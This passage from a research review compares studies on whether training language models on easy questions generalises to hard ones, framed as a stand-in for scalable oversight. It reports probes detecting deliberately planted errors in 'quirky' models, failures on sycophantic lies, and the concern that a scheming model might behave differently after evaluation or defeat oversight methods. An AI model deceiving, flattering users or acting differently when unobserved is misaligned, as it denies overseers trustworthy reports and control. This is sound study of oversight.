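### Why the studies disagree

| | Hase and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty ratings | Mostly people | People | Thousands of models |
| Split | Two or three groups | Two adjacent groups | Ten bins |
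| Main comparison | No examples, and hard examples | Majority voting, and training on all levels | No fine-tuning |
| Training | A few examples in the prompt, probes, light fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning of all weights |
| Models | Mainly base models | Base models for mathematics | Models already trained to follow instructions |

Kordi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty ratings. If human labels barely track what models find hard, then a "hard" set chosen by people contains many questions that are easy for a model, and the two sides of the split overlap. This plausibly explains some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because Hase and colleagues also used a model-based measure and the recovered gap stayed high. That measure rated a question as harder when several smaller models gave the right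 answer a lower probability.

The size of the gap between training and test difficulty probably matters more, and the two studies agree on this. When Hase and colleagues tested on college science, the score fell from 97% with high-school examples to 74% with eighth-grade ones and 57% with third-grade ones. Most of this decline doesn't show up in their usual splits because those had only two or three groups.

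The same result can look good or bad depending on the baseline. Suppose a model gets 40.0% of hard questions right without training, 41.0% after easy training and 41.2% after hard training. Easy training adds one percentage point, which would be nearly invisible on a chart of improvements, but it recovers 83% of the gap between no training and hard training. Kordi and colleagues left out scores for models trained and tested on the same bin, so their charts don't show how much hard training would have helped on the hardest questions.

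Finally, the studies start from different kinds of model. A base model gains a lot from being shown how to answer, while a model that already follows instructions has less to gain, and fine-tuning all its weights on a few hundred examples gives it more opportunity to get worse. The MATH results do not directly conflict, since every MATH problem in the later study falls in the earlier study's hard half.

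The obvious next experiment is to train the same models in both ways, split the same questions by both kinds of rating, and report accuracy without training, after training on easy questions, and after training on hard ones.

Recent work on reinforcement learning mostly supports the pessimistic view that models trained on easy problems generalise poorly to harder ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained a separate model on each of five difficulty levels, and those trained on easier levels did not generalise to harder ones. The researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on the test set, so the exact scores are too favourable. In *POPE* (2026), adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model then levelled off below one trained on the hard problems alone. *Learning from Less* (2026) had more mixed results. On a counting task, models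 trained on easy questions failed on harder ones, while models trained on a mixture did about equally well at every level. On graph problems, both kinds of model struggled, largely because they ran out of tokens.

### Easy tasks as a stand-in for checkable ones

Much of the interest in these splits comes from scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of how to give a model a good training signal when people can't easily tell whether its output is right. A person can check a school mathematics problem but perhaps not a long proof or a plan for an experiment. If training on tasks people can check made models reliable on tasks they can't, much of the problem would go away. Researchers can't test this directly because they have no way to score the uncheckable tasks. Instead, they split a dataset by difficulty, using easy questions to represent tasks people can check and hard questions to represent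 tasks they can't.

Easy data has the advantage that people label it more accurately. Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some training examples, with hard examples mislabelled at twice the rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, a probe trained on easy examples did better on hard MMLU questions than one trained on hard examples.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a difficulty split to study models whose answers cannot be trusted. The researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and trained probes on the models' activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The best probing method, trained on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested on the hardest quarter, recovered 75% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. A probe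 trained on easy questions could therefore often find the right answer to a hard question in the model's activations, even when the model's output was wrong.

This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the models to make these errors when a single word was present. The models had also learned to answer the same questions correctly without that word, so the network contained a right answer to find.

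### Harder tests of the same idea

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets meant to be more challenging. They trained an easy-to-hard probe on statements that one number is larger than another, and tested both the probe and label-free methods on harder material.

In one test, a method had to identify which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation or a change of tense did much less harm. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

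The easy-to-hard probe did better at recognising malicious computer commands. Canavan and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. In a third test, the probe and the other methods were about as confident on political opinions, which have no right answer, as on mathematics.

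Comparing two numbers is easier than detecting malicious commands, but it is also a different kind of task, so these failures can't be attributed to difficulty alone. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shows the effect of changing the kind of task more clearly. Probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statement worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model goes along with what the user believes. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. A usable signal therefore existed, but most of the narrower training sets did not produce a probe that used it.

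### What the stand-in leaves out

People have already answered the hard questions in these experiments. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot answer reliably even with extreme effort, such as unsolved scientific problems.

A high score on the hard questions in a benchmark such as MATH doesn't show whether a model learned to give the true answer or the answer a human checker would accept. As with the shortcuts discussed at the beginning, no amount of easy training data can separate these two rules, because they agree on tasks that people can check well. They differ on tasks where checkers make mistakes, which are the tasks that matter here. But people have also verified the answers to MATH's hard questions, so a model that learned either rule could score well on them. Researchers have tried to distinguish the rules by using quirky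 models and prompts with an agreeing character, on questions whose answers the researchers know.

Uncheckable tasks may also differ in kind from the easy ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers training a model to predict the results of safety experiments, in the hope that it can then predict whether another model will scheme against its developers after release. The training task only shows how models behave while someone is evaluating them, and a scheming model might behave differently afterwards. Still, the two tasks look alike, and skill at one might well carry over to the other.

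These experiments also do not include a model that tries to defeat the method, which Canavan and colleagues list among the things they did not test. They also point out that without right answers to compare against, people may not notice that a method has stopped working in real use until it fails catastrophically. In a benchmark experiment, the same failure shows up as a lower score.
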